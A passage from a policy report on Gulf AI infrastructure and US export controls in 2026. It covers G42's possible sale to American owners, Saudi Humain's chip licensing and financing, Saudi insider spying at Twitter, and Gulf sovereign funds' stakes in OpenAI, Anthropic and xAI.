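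In July the *Wall Street Journal* reported that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). A Bloomberg report in early September, summarised in Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026), said the sum under discussion was in the billions of dollars. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option was a new entity in the United States. They had made no final decision, and G42 said it did not comment on confidential discussions.

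Microsoft and Silver Lake already own shares in G42, but an American majority owner would have much more power. It could appoint most of the board, replace the chief executive and order staff to hand over customer records. US courts and congressional committees could demand documents from the owner, and prosecutors could charge its executives if they knowingly broke export law. For such reasons, Just Security expects American ownership to give the US government greater oversight of G42.

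But the campus would still be in Abu Dhabi, where Sheikh Tahnoon's brother rules and Emirati police can enter the buildings. Most of the staff would probably still need Emirati residence permits, so an engineer who reported a suspicious customer to the American owner could lose the right to live there. Sheikh Tahnoon might also keep a large minority stake, a seat on the board or a contractual veto, and he would remain the national security adviser even if he sold every share.

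American owners would have their own reasons to keep quiet about violations. A company that had paid billions of dollars for G42 would lose much of that money if the US government cut off G42's supply of chips, and it would have influence in Congress that an Emirati company lacks. So although a sale would make violations easier to investigate, it might make them harder to punish.

Becoming a US company could also help G42 outside the UAE. In November BIS began requiring licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempted qualifying buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. If G42 qualified, it could build data centres in those countries more easily than its non-US competitors.

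The deadline does give Washington some leverage. The two finished buildings account for only 4 percent of the campus's planned power, so nearly all of G42's growth is still ahead. Investors will also hesitate to finance buildings that might stand empty.

The pressure falls mainly on G42, though, because the other approvals have no end date. Oracle or Microsoft could fill the remaining buildings. Emirati ministries could buy chips too, and might ask Core42 to run them. Exporters would then have to work out whether Core42 was only a contractor or an end user that needed its own approval, which the rule does not settle.

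### Rewards and returns

BIS gave three main reasons for the UAE's new status: its help against Iran, its investment in the United States and its own export controls. Rewarding the UAE for past help against Iran may encourage other partners to help in future wars, but it gives Washington no leverage over what the UAE does next with its chips. Freifeld added that the change creates revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

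BIS put Emirati investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion. The UAE's trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said in July that the country was ahead of schedule on its $1.4 trillion pledge, and dismissed the argument that chip exports to the Gulf open a route to China. But the rule makes it harder for Washington to enforce that pledge, because Lutnick can no longer withhold G42's licences until Abu Dhabi invests, as he did in 2025.

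The claim about export controls is the most open to challenge. BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade, yet the UAE is the only A:5 country in none of the four international groups that coordinate export controls: the Wassenaar Arrangement (weapons and dual-use goods), the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Members agree on common control lists and share information, such as which buyers they have refused. India joined three of the four before Washington gave it A:5 status in 2018.

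Membership is an imperfect test because Russia belongs to three of the groups and could block an Emirati application, since they admit new members by consensus. The UAE's own conduct is a better guide. G42's removal of Huawei equipment counts in the UAE's favour, but the equipment in RSF territory in Sudan that matched earlier exports to the UAE is a reason for concern. The UAE denies arming the RSF.

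Just Security makes the broadest case against the rule. It argues that the administration gave away control over computing power, which may be one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets in the coming years, and got little visible in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no public concessions over China or Russia. Emirati officials reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42, but that would also bring G42 money and secure its supply of chips.

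BIS estimates that exporters will file only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving them 25 hours of work and $950. But each application gave US officials a chance to ask about an end user, attach a condition or wait for the UAE to keep a promise, as Washington did while G42 removed Huawei's equipment. An official who doubted an application could simply delay it. Washington can still take a company off the list, but that would be a public act against a partner.

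Defenders of the rule can reply that the old licensing process mostly caused delays, and that its most visible condition, investment, had little to do with security. If G42 keeps better controls than the licences required, officials lose little by no longer reviewing its applications.

Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, made a similar argument in response to commentary he called "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). According to 商傳媒, he said that Core42 had built its safeguards with help from the US government and Microsoft, and that it would not relax them now that the UAE's status had changed. He described Core42's physical and digital security as a "gold standard".

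The best evidence for his view is a monitoring system that G42 agreed to build before the rule. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional committee in February 2026 that the "unprecedented" system would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules. If it works, it could reveal more about remote customers than any licence application. Its value would depend on whether the data came directly from the machines or passed through G42 first, and on whether G42 could switch the system off without penalty. According to Just Security, new purchases come without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments, so G42 may now largely decide whether to keep these safeguards.

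Just Security warned in July that ending the licences also removed the limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres, because the licences contained those limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed part of the criticism with its November rule, which set a threshold that restored a limit, including for G42. Chinese customers can still rent smaller amounts of computing power. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. This suggests that officials outside the Commerce Department wanted tighter control than Commerce had provided.

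In the same rule, Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in the five countries with new licence requirements, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The UAE was not one of them. Malaysia and Singapore now face a chip licence requirement partly because goods pass through them easily, whereas BIS had cited the UAE's role as a "critical global commercial and logistics hub" as a reason to treat it better.

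The UAE welcomed its upgrade as a boost to trade, technology and defence ties (Ata (2026), in *UAE welcomes US decision to upgrade its export control classification*). Other governments are likely to want the same. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned a general replacement for the Diffusion Rule, and Morgan Lewis expects the UAE's terms to become the template for other Gulf states. In November the Commerce Department agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips (U.S. Department of Commerce (2026), in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*). ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the administration's new term for AI.) At the price of G42's first chips, $20 billion would buy about 690,000 chips. Qatar has not joined A:5, so Washington can still attach conditions to each licence,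 but Qatar can now ask for the UAE's terms.

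## Saudi Arabia: Humain under continued licensing

Saudi Arabia did not get the export status that the UAE gained in July 2026, so its national AI company, Humain, still needs American licences for advanced chips. Humain wants more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2034, more than the whole Abu Dhabi campus. By late 2026 it had found money and customers for only a small part of that, so licences were probably not yet its main constraint.

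### Owners and targets

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), once Humain's sole owner, now holds 51 percent, and Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, has bought the other 49 percent, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The transaction involved 9.9 billion riyals (about $2.6 billion) in contributions for future investment. Aramco brings money but is hardly an independent check on a company that the crown prince chairs.

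Published targets for 2030 differ. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gave 1.9 gigawatts, rising to over 6 gigawatts by 2034. Two months later, Arab News gave 3 gigawatts for 2030. Either 2030 target would be more than four times the capacity of all the kingdom's data centres in early 2026, which official Saudi data put at 467 megawatts, up from 68 megawatts in 2021.

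Humain has at least secured the land. MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026) reports that the company wanted sites across the country to reduce risk and give it several fibre-optic routes. Spreading the sites looks sensible now that the Houthis attack Saudi Arabia every week.

### What Humain has ordered and built

| Project | Capacity | Latest reported position |
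|---|---|---|
| Riyadh and Dammam | 100 MW each | Under construction in March 2026, with opening due by June |
| Neom, first phase | 100 MW | Construction under way; operations due from late 2027 |
| Nvidia expansion, Blackwell chips | 14 MW | Deployment due to start in late 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion, Vera Rubin chips | 70 MW | Due in mid-2027, subject to final agreements |
| Venture with AMD and Cisco | 100 MW | Announced in November 2025 |
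| Data centre with xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 |

The rows can't simply be added up, because some of the chips may go into buildings that appear elsewhere in the table.

Riyadh and Dammam are the most likely places to find working machines. Humain had begun installing AI racks from the American chip maker Qualcomm by March, according to MEA Tech Watch. The size of the two sites is uncertain. Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025) earlier reported an initial capacity of "as much as 100 megawatts", apparently for both together.

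The campus at Neom, a state development on the Red Sea coast, is at an earlier stage. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) gives the planned total as 360 megawatts. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, would take up to 50 megawatts. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes the agreement as a preliminary framework, so Nebius may still take less, or nothing.

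Nebius rents computing power to other companies, so Humain could check Nebius thoroughly and still know little about who was using the chips. A licence that required Humain to vet only its direct customers would not cover those users.

The Nvidia expansion announced in October has a similar arrangement. An unnamed American customer would get 50 of the 70 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips, according to a report in The National that EconoTimes summarised. Humain's own cloud service would get the other 20. The expansion's 27,000 chips are few compared with Humain's November 2025 plan for up to 600,000 over three years in Saudi Arabia and the United States.

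The data centre Humain plans with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would be about six times as large as the Nvidia expansion. The American Bazaar reported the plan alongside the smaller venture with AMD and Cisco. Humain has also invested in xAI, so it has an interest in its prospective tenant's success.

### Loans for chips and power lines

On 8 November 2026 Humain signed two loan agreements with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, together worth up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that up to $293 million would pay for chips with a load of about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt.

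Humain's Nvidia orders imply 2.3 to 3.1 kilowatts per chip, so 25 megawatts would run roughly 8,000 to 11,000 chips. The grid loan is for 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much. Building the connections first is reasonable, because substations take years and chips become outdated quickly, but a grid connection of that size isn't evidence that anyone has paid for the computers to use it.

The loans are the first under a January framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts. If chips for 25 megawatts cost $293 million, chips for 250 would cost about $2.9 billion, so Humain would have to find at least $1.7 billion elsewhere.

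Hancock reports that Humain is already preparing to list its shares, aims to do so in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and is seeking investors for a $2.5 billion data-centre fund. Kurt Davis Jr, a financial adviser at Alvarez & Marsal, told her that PIF wants its companies to rely less on state money. He also noted that with a 2029 listing, the public would be investing before most of the construction spending had taken place.

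At the American construction costs given earlier, $10 million to $11 million per megawatt, buildings for 6 gigawatts would cost $60 billion to $66 billion, excluding chips. The Aramco contributions, the November loans and the proposed fund total less than $6 billion. Humain could borrow much more if it had long contracts with reliable tenants, which is why the Nebius agreement matters even though it is small.

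Humain is also using investment to attract tenants. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said its planned venture fund of $10 billion or more would back only companies that agreed to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. A start-up that took the money would find it harder to leave if Saudi officials later asked for its data.

### Buying chips from Group D

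The Bureau of Industry and Security's table of country groups, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, still lists Saudi Arabia in Group D, where the UAE was until July. It does not list Saudi Arabia anywhere in Group A.

If Humain wanted 10,000 GB300 chips in January 2027, an order G42 could place without a licence, the exporter would have to apply for one. Officials reviewing the application could ask about tenants, object or add conditions. If BIS approved, Humain could receive the quantity in the licence but would need further permission to pass the chips to another Saudi company. A Saudi ministry would also need a licence, whereas Emirati ministries do not. xAI can receive chips in the UAE without a licence but would ordinarily need one for its Saudi data centre.

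Licences can also be stricter than the general rules. A licence for Humain could ban Chinese customers altogether, whereas the November 2026 rule allows small rentals. It could restrict the chips to named buildings and require usage logs. The Commerce Department did not publish the detailed conditions for the 35,000 chips it authorised in November 2025, so it is unknown whether the existing licence does any of this.

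That allowance may last a while. The November chip loan would pay for less than a third of the chips it permits. The October expansion is harder to judge, because a Vera Rubin chip is faster than a GB300 and will probably use up more of the allowance. If each counted as two GB300s, the expansion would equal 48,000 GB300s and exceed the allowance. But if the American customer obtained its own licence for its roughly 15,000 chips, Humain's share at that rate would equal only 18,000.

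Humain's other main suppliers, AMD and Qualcomm, are also American. Fortune (2025) reported that Humain agreed to deploy 500 megawatts of AMD chips over five years and 200 megawatts of Qualcomm chips. These deals make Humain less dependent on Nvidia without reducing its dependence on the US government.

### Humain's promises about China

Humain has said that it will not buy equipment from Huawei. This promise was easier to make than G42's, because Humain was a new company with few machines to remove. It also applies only to Humain. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and the telecoms companies, ministries and other businesses that use its equipment are not bound by the promise.

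Any enforceable promise about Chinese customers would be in the unpublished licence conditions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Humain must reject every company with a Chinese parent or only those on an American blacklist, nor what it must do if Nebius finds such a customer.

Fortune named Aramco, Humain's second-largest owner, among Saudi companies that had spoken publicly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. This suggests that Saudi companies see no need to choose between American hardware and Chinese software. Running a downloaded Chinese model on American chips does not give its developer any computing power, whereas renting the chips to DeepSeek would. A licence that said only "no Chinese technology" would leave room for argument about whether it covered either practice.

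### Saudi agents inside Twitter

According to US prosecutors, Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 to look up the private details of people who criticised the government. This is the Saudi case most directly relevant to hosting data, although it took place at an American company, on servers outside the kingdom.

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East. Bader al-Asaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, gave him a luxury watch, and payments of at least $300,000 followed. Abouammo looked up the email address and phone number behind an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

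Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer whose job was to keep the site running, had much wider access. Prosecutors said he began searching accounts within a week of meeting al-Asaker in Washington in May 2015, and had looked at more than 6,000 by November. The records included phone numbers and IP addresses. A government can often identify an anonymous user from either by asking the local telecoms company who the customer is.

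Saudi Arabia also had a lawful way to ask for such information. Its police had sent Twitter emergency requests about at least 33 of the accounts that Alzabarah searched. Twitter's lawyers could assess and refuse those requests, but they could not refuse Alzabarah's searches because they did not know about them.

Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him in December 2015. The Justice Department charged both men in 2019, along with an alleged go-between, Ahmed Almutairi. The Saudi embassy did not immediately comment. Alzabarah and Almutairi have never stood trial in the United States, which has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

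Abouammo's lawyers argued that he had only done his job. In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, money laundering and other offences, but acquitted him of several fraud charges. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024. The Supreme Court later agreed to consider whether San Francisco was the right place to try him for falsifying an invoice he had created at home in Seattle, a question that does not affect his conviction as a foreign agent.

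The consequences for the people whose details were taken are harder to prove. Saudi police arrested Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker, in 2018, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison over posts on an anonymous satirical account. His family believes the Twitter agents exposed him. The timing is consistent with this, but the police could have identified him some other way.

A recruiter would have more leverage over employees at a data centre in Riyadh. Alzabarah lived in California and could have refused or gone to the FBI with less to fear than an engineer living in the kingdom, whose residence permit and family may depend on the state. The practical defence is to limit what any one employee can see. An engineer who repairs servers does not need customers' phone numbers, and software can flag unexplained searches when they number in the hundreds, long before they reach 6,000.

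### The Khashoggi killing

In October 2018 Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who wrote for the *Washington Post*, inside the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. In a report published in 2021, US intelligence assessed that the crown prince had approved an operation to capture or kill him. The crown prince denies ordering it. A Saudi court imprisoned eight people over the killing.

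The United States sanctioned some of those involved in the killing and restricted visas, but did not sanction the crown prince. President Biden visited him in 2022, and that November his administration told a US court that the crown prince was immune from a lawsuit over the killing. On 18 November 2025 President Trump received the crown prince at the White House and said that the prince "knew nothing about it". The Commerce Department authorised chip exports to Humain the following day.

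This gives Saudi officials reason to think that US anger over even a very serious act will fade within a few years, sooner than a data centre reaches the end of its life. It does not show that Humain would misuse a customer's data.

### Data embassies

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law to address foreigners' worries about storing data in the kingdom. The law would let some data centres there operate under foreign law. Such sites are usually called data embassies. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important government records in Luxembourg under an agreement the two countries signed in 2017.

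| Type of hub in the Saudi draft | User | Law that would apply to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Private | One foreign government | That government's law, under an agreement with the kingdom |
| Extended | A data-centre operator with a foreign state's backing | The foreign state's law, under a similar agreement |
| Virtual | Customers of a cloud provider in the kingdom | The law of a foreign state that the Saudi authorities have approved |

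The consultation closed in May 2025, and the law was still a draft at the end of that year. It would need final approval and, for the private and extended hubs, an agreement with each foreign state. Until then, a company should assume that Saudi law applies to data it stores in the kingdom.

The law would help most against formal demands. If a Saudi ministry ordered an American cloud company to hand over a dissident's messages, the company could answer that only an American court had authority over the messages. If the Saudi government broke into the site, it would violate an agreement with another government, which is more serious than pressuring a private company.

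It would do little against an insider. The men at Twitter took data that foreign law already covered, and they needed no Saudi court order to do so. It also could not physically stop the host from cutting the power or sending in police. The king can amend Saudi law by decree, and a foreign company would struggle to find a Saudi court willing to enforce the old version against him.

Encryption would close part of this gap if customers kept the keys outside the kingdom, because anyone who copied the stored data could not read it. Chips normally have to decrypt data to work on it, but some recent Nvidia chips can shield it from the people who run the machine. An AI model's weights need the same protection, since a developer that rents computing time in Riyadh has to load them there.

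Data embassies could also obstruct American inspectors, because a foreign government with its own hub might claim that nobody may enter without its consent. BIS could refuse to license chips for any hub whose user has not agreed to inspections, a condition it can still impose in Saudi Arabia.

### Washington's hold over Riyadh

On paper, the United States has much more control over Humain than over G42. It can slow an order, reject a tenant or ask for better security before each new batch of chips. It has largely given up these powers over G42 until April 2027.

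There is little public evidence that Washington has used this control over Humain for security purposes. Capacity reported Amin as saying in August 2025 that the timing of chip deliveries depended on American approval, and Humain waited from May to November for its authorisation. But G42 waited just as long, and its delay was at least partly about investment. The approvals came as the crown prince raised his own investment pledge to nearly $1 trillion. No refusal or suspension of a licence for Humain has become public, though BIS would not normally announce one.

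The threat of refusing licenses is also weaker while Humain lacks the buildings and money to use many more chips. It will become stronger as the company borrows, because lenders will not want to finance data halls that have no chips. A share listing in New York would add some oversight, since Humain would have to publish audited accounts and warn investors about risks to its chip supply.

Humain may be seeking outside investors partly to escape licensing. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute's memo on the 2025 approvals, told Hancock that foreign capital would prepare the company for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". This is Soliman's interpretation, and Humain needs the money regardless of licensing.

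The next test could come in mid-2027, when Humain wants its Vera Rubin chips. G42's approval expires that April, so BIS may have to consider both companies' requests within a few months of each other. If BIS renews G42's approval without a change of ownership or new security conditions, Humain will have a good argument for the same treatment.

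## Gulf sovereign funds as shareholders in AI companies

Humain has invested $3 billion in xAI and plans to house the company's computers in Saudi Arabia. Gulf state funds have also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Shares give a government much less control than owning a data center and its electricity supply, but a shareholder can have influence beyond its votes.

### Known stakes

The biggest Gulf investor is MGX, which Mubadala and G42 founded. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX's first fund attracted $49 billion in commitments, $4 billion more than planned. Developers usually announce the size of a funding round and the names of the main investors, but not how much each paid or what rights it received.

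| Fund | Developer | Date | Fund's own sum | Whole round or sale | Board seat, votes, information rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala, through a subsidiary | Anthropic | March 2024 | About $500 million | $884 million | No votes; the rest undisclosed |
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024 | Undisclosed | $6.6 billion | Undisclosed |
| MGX and QIA | xAI | December 2024 | Undisclosed | $6 billion | Undisclosed |
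| QIA | Anthropic | September 2025 | Undisclosed | $13 billion | Undisclosed |
| MGX and QIA | xAI | January 2026 | Undisclosed | $20 billion | Undisclosed |
| Humain | xAI | February 2026 | $3 billion | Part of the same $20 billion | Undisclosed |
| MGX and QIA | Anthropic | February 2026 | Undisclosed | $30 billion | Undisclosed |
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | Undisclosed | $122 billion | Undisclosed |
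| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | Undisclosed | $65 billion | Undisclosed |
| MGX | Anthropic | November 2026, on the stock market | Undisclosed | $93.5 billion | Ordinary voting shares |

The table may be incomplete, because funds can also buy shares privately from employees or earlier investors. PIF holds its known interest in xAI through Humain, of which it owns 51 percent. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so xAI's investors now hold SpaceX shares.

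Anthropic's listing gives a rough idea of how much of it MGX owns. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The number of shares follows from the average price MGX paid:

shares held = gain ÷ (market price − average price paid)

At an average of $20 a share, MGX would hold about 260 million shares, and at $40 about 350 million. Valuations in earlier rounds imply very roughly $25 a share in February and just under $60 in May, so an average between $20 and $40 seems plausible. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Amazon's holding as 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6 percent, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion. MGX would therefore own 2.0 to 2.6 percent of Anthropic and would have paid $5 billion to $14 billion for it.

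*Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business news report from 界面, describes MGX as one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors apart from the company's founders and strategic partners.

### Anthropic's change of mind

The crypto exchange FTX bought about 8 percent of Anthropic for $500 million in 2021 and went bankrupt the following year. In early 2024, as FTX's administrators sought buyers for the shares, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds. A Mubadala subsidiary was allowed to buy, and in March it agreed to take more than half of the first batch.

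Reputation may explain the distinction between Saudi and Emirati money better than security does, since the Khashoggi killing had made Saudi money more embarrassing. Emirati money also raised security concerns. Two months before FTX sold its Anthropic shares, the chairman of the House China committee had asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42, in which Mubadala was an investor. The proceeds of the sale went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic did not come to depend on Abu Dhabi for funds.

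In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED published parts of the message in *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. Amodei acknowledged that the money would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside", but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

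Amodei gave a financial reason for seeking Gulf investment. He estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion of capital available and thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*. "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, as The American Bazaar reported.

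The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasted the memo with Amodei's earlier view that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI is introduced. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it computing power. He still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf because he thought authoritarian governments could use them to gain military advantage or to pressure democracies. Anthropic would look for purely financial investments that gave the investor no leverage over its technology.

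Amodei also acknowledged that an investor that might pay into later rounds would have some soft power over the company, and that the largest sums might be hard to raise without concessions. He planned to find out how much Anthropic could raise without making concessions, and to refuse if investors asked for any. Qatar's fund invested within two months, and MGX helped lead the February 2026 round.

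### What MGX's votes are worth

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document with which it applied in October to sell shares to the public, set out five classes of common stock. Four of them matter most for control:

- **Class A** shares, the kind the public can buy, have one vote each.
- **Class N** shares have the same claim on profits but normally no vote. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold most of them.
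- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1 percent of the general vote and no claim on profits.
- **Class T** shares let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board.

Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the company's seven directors. The general vote elects the other three, and the founders' share is enough to decide that vote. Existing trustees choose new trustees, so shareholders cannot influence the four seats by choosing trustees either.

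If all of MGX's shares are Class A, it has about 1.4 to 1.8 percent of the general vote. Amazon and Google hold 28 percent of the stock without votes, so Class A shares make up at most 72 percent of the stock, and together they carry 49.9 percent of the vote. Even if MGX quadrupled its holding, it would not have enough votes to elect a director.

A Gulf fund could gain votes by buying Anthropic's Class N shares from Amazon, since these generally become Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. But the founders would outvote all the Class A holders combined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees can jointly overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. A government that wanted to influence Anthropic's decisions would probably do better to persuade a founder or a trustee than to buy more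 shares.

### Influence without votes

Amazon and Google show how a shareholder with no vote can still have power over a developer, in this case Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that the cloud companies can see its prices and might favour other customers when computing power is short. Zinner notes that such rights are not evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

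Gulf investors have linked deals of this kind with other developers. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, and its sister company G42 is building OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi. Humain invested in xAI three months after the two companies announced their 500-megawatt data centre. In France, MGX plans to develop up to 3 gigawatts of capacity with the developer Mistral, which will get priority access, and the state investment bank Bpifrance. Each deal might have made commercial sense on its own, so the pattern alone does not show that an investment secured a data centre. The clearest evidence of a condition is still Humain's requirement that companies receiving its venture money compute or hire in Saudi Arabia. There is no public sign of a similar arrangement between Anthropic and a Gulf host.

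Dependence on the next funding round is easier to measure. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed in October. In November it sold 1.127 billion shares to the public (Anthropic 2026) and others to seven technology companies, none of them from the Gulf, and it expects to keep about $117 billion from these sales. The two sums total about $248 billion, three and a half times the $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year from 30 September. Investors also ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic offered, so it could easily have replaced MGX.

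In July 2025, Amodei thought Anthropic's ability to keep up might depend on Gulf money. His memo is good evidence that the prospect of money can change a company's policy before any investor has asked for anything. Anthropic may need large sums again, because its long-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, but it can now raise the money from the stock market.

Private investors also learn things before the public does. OpenAI told its investors that it had ended September 2026 with annual revenue running at about $50 billion, Gulf News reported. At an MGX board review in October, directors noted strong revenue growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic. This could matter in Abu Dhabi because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and G42, the company building OpenAI's cluster. If MGX's figures reached G42, it would know how much its tenant could afford. No public evidence shows that this has happened,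 and revenue figures are far less dangerous than model weights. Now that Anthropic is listed, US securities rules generally forbid it from giving favoured shareholders important information before everyone else, unless they agree to keep it confidential.

Reluctance to offend an investor is the hardest influence to detect, because a company that decides to say nothing leaves no record. A developer's silence on Sudan would prove little, since AI companies seldom comment on foreign wars. There is some evidence against self-censorship at Anthropic. *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay Amodei published in January 2026, four months after Qatar invested, warned that undemocratic governments could seize data centres on their territory, though he considered China the greater danger. MGX helped lead Anthropic's next funding round the following month. This shows that one company popular with investors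 could voice such criticism without losing them, but a start-up with a single Gulf backer might be more careful.

### What CFIUS reviews

CFIUS, the Treasury-led committee that reviews foreign investments, can negotiate conditions or ask the president to block a deal. Until 2018 it could examine only deals that might give a foreign investor control of an American business. Congress then let it review some smaller investments in companies involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

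| What a foreign fund receives | Can CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|
| Control of the company | Yes, for any American business |
| A board or observer seat | Yes, if the company is in one of the sensitive categories |
| Access to nonpublic technical information | Yes, in the same categories |
| A small stake with ordinary votes and financial reports | Generally no |
| Influence from a possible later investment | No |
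| A separate contract to host the developer's computers abroad | Generally no |

Large AI developers probably fall into the sensitive categories because of the personal data they hold. But the rules do not treat financial results as technical information, so MGX could receive a developer's revenue figures every month without bringing its investment under review. A state-owned fund must notify CFIUS before it acquires 25 percent or more of the votes in a sensitive company. That threshold is about ten times MGX's estimated share of Anthropic's stock. Some investments involving export-controlled technology require a filing below that threshold.

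In 2023 Bloomberg reported that CFIUS had forced Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI, an American chip start-up. CFIUS keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has examined any of the Gulf investments in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. If MGX later obtained an observer seat at one of these companies, CFIUS could review that change even though the original purchase was passive.

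The largest gap in oversight is that the share purchase and the deals around it are reviewed separately. CFIUS might find nothing wrong with MGX's stake in OpenAI while the Commerce Department reviews the chips for OpenAI's cluster in Abu Dhabi. Neither would necessarily consider how much leverage the stake and the chip deal together give Sheikh Tahnoon. The president also has the final say on blocking a deal, so his conflict of interest over World Liberty applies to these share purchases too.

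### Qatar's fund and its own AI company

Qatar has invested in Anthropic and xAI through the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which has more than $500 billion in assets, according to outside estimates. QIA has been less prominent than MGX in 2026. The announcement of Anthropic's May round that GIC (2026) published lists MGX but not QIA among the significant investors, although QIA may have kept the shares it already had.

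Qatar started building computing capacity later than its neighbours. In December 2025 QIA set up an AI company, Qai, which formed a $20 billion partnership with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield to build AI infrastructure in Qatar and abroad. American construction costs and Humain's chip loan together suggest a cost of about $22 million per megawatt. At that rate, if Qai and Brookfield spent the full $20 billion in Qatar, they could build about 900 megawatts, less than a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus. The chip imports that Washington agreed to in November 2026 seem to be more than the partnership could afford.

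Qatar is useful to Washington mostly for diplomatic and military reasons. It hosts the Al Udeid air base, and it has mediated between the United States and the Taliban and between Israel and Hamas. A mediator needs both sides to trust it, which gives Qatar a reason to avoid a scandal over a customer's data. But it also has to keep talking to groups that Washington sanctions. And American officials may not want to confront it over a suspicious data-centre tenant while they need its help in a hostage negotiation.

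The American military presence in Qatar has not protected the country from attack. Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in June 2025, and Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in Doha that September. Three weeks later, President Trump promised by executive order to treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States. Qatar's shareholding in Anthropic is one of its few AI assets that an enemy cannot bomb, so such stakes may become more attractive as the region becomes more dangerous.

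### The case for taking the money

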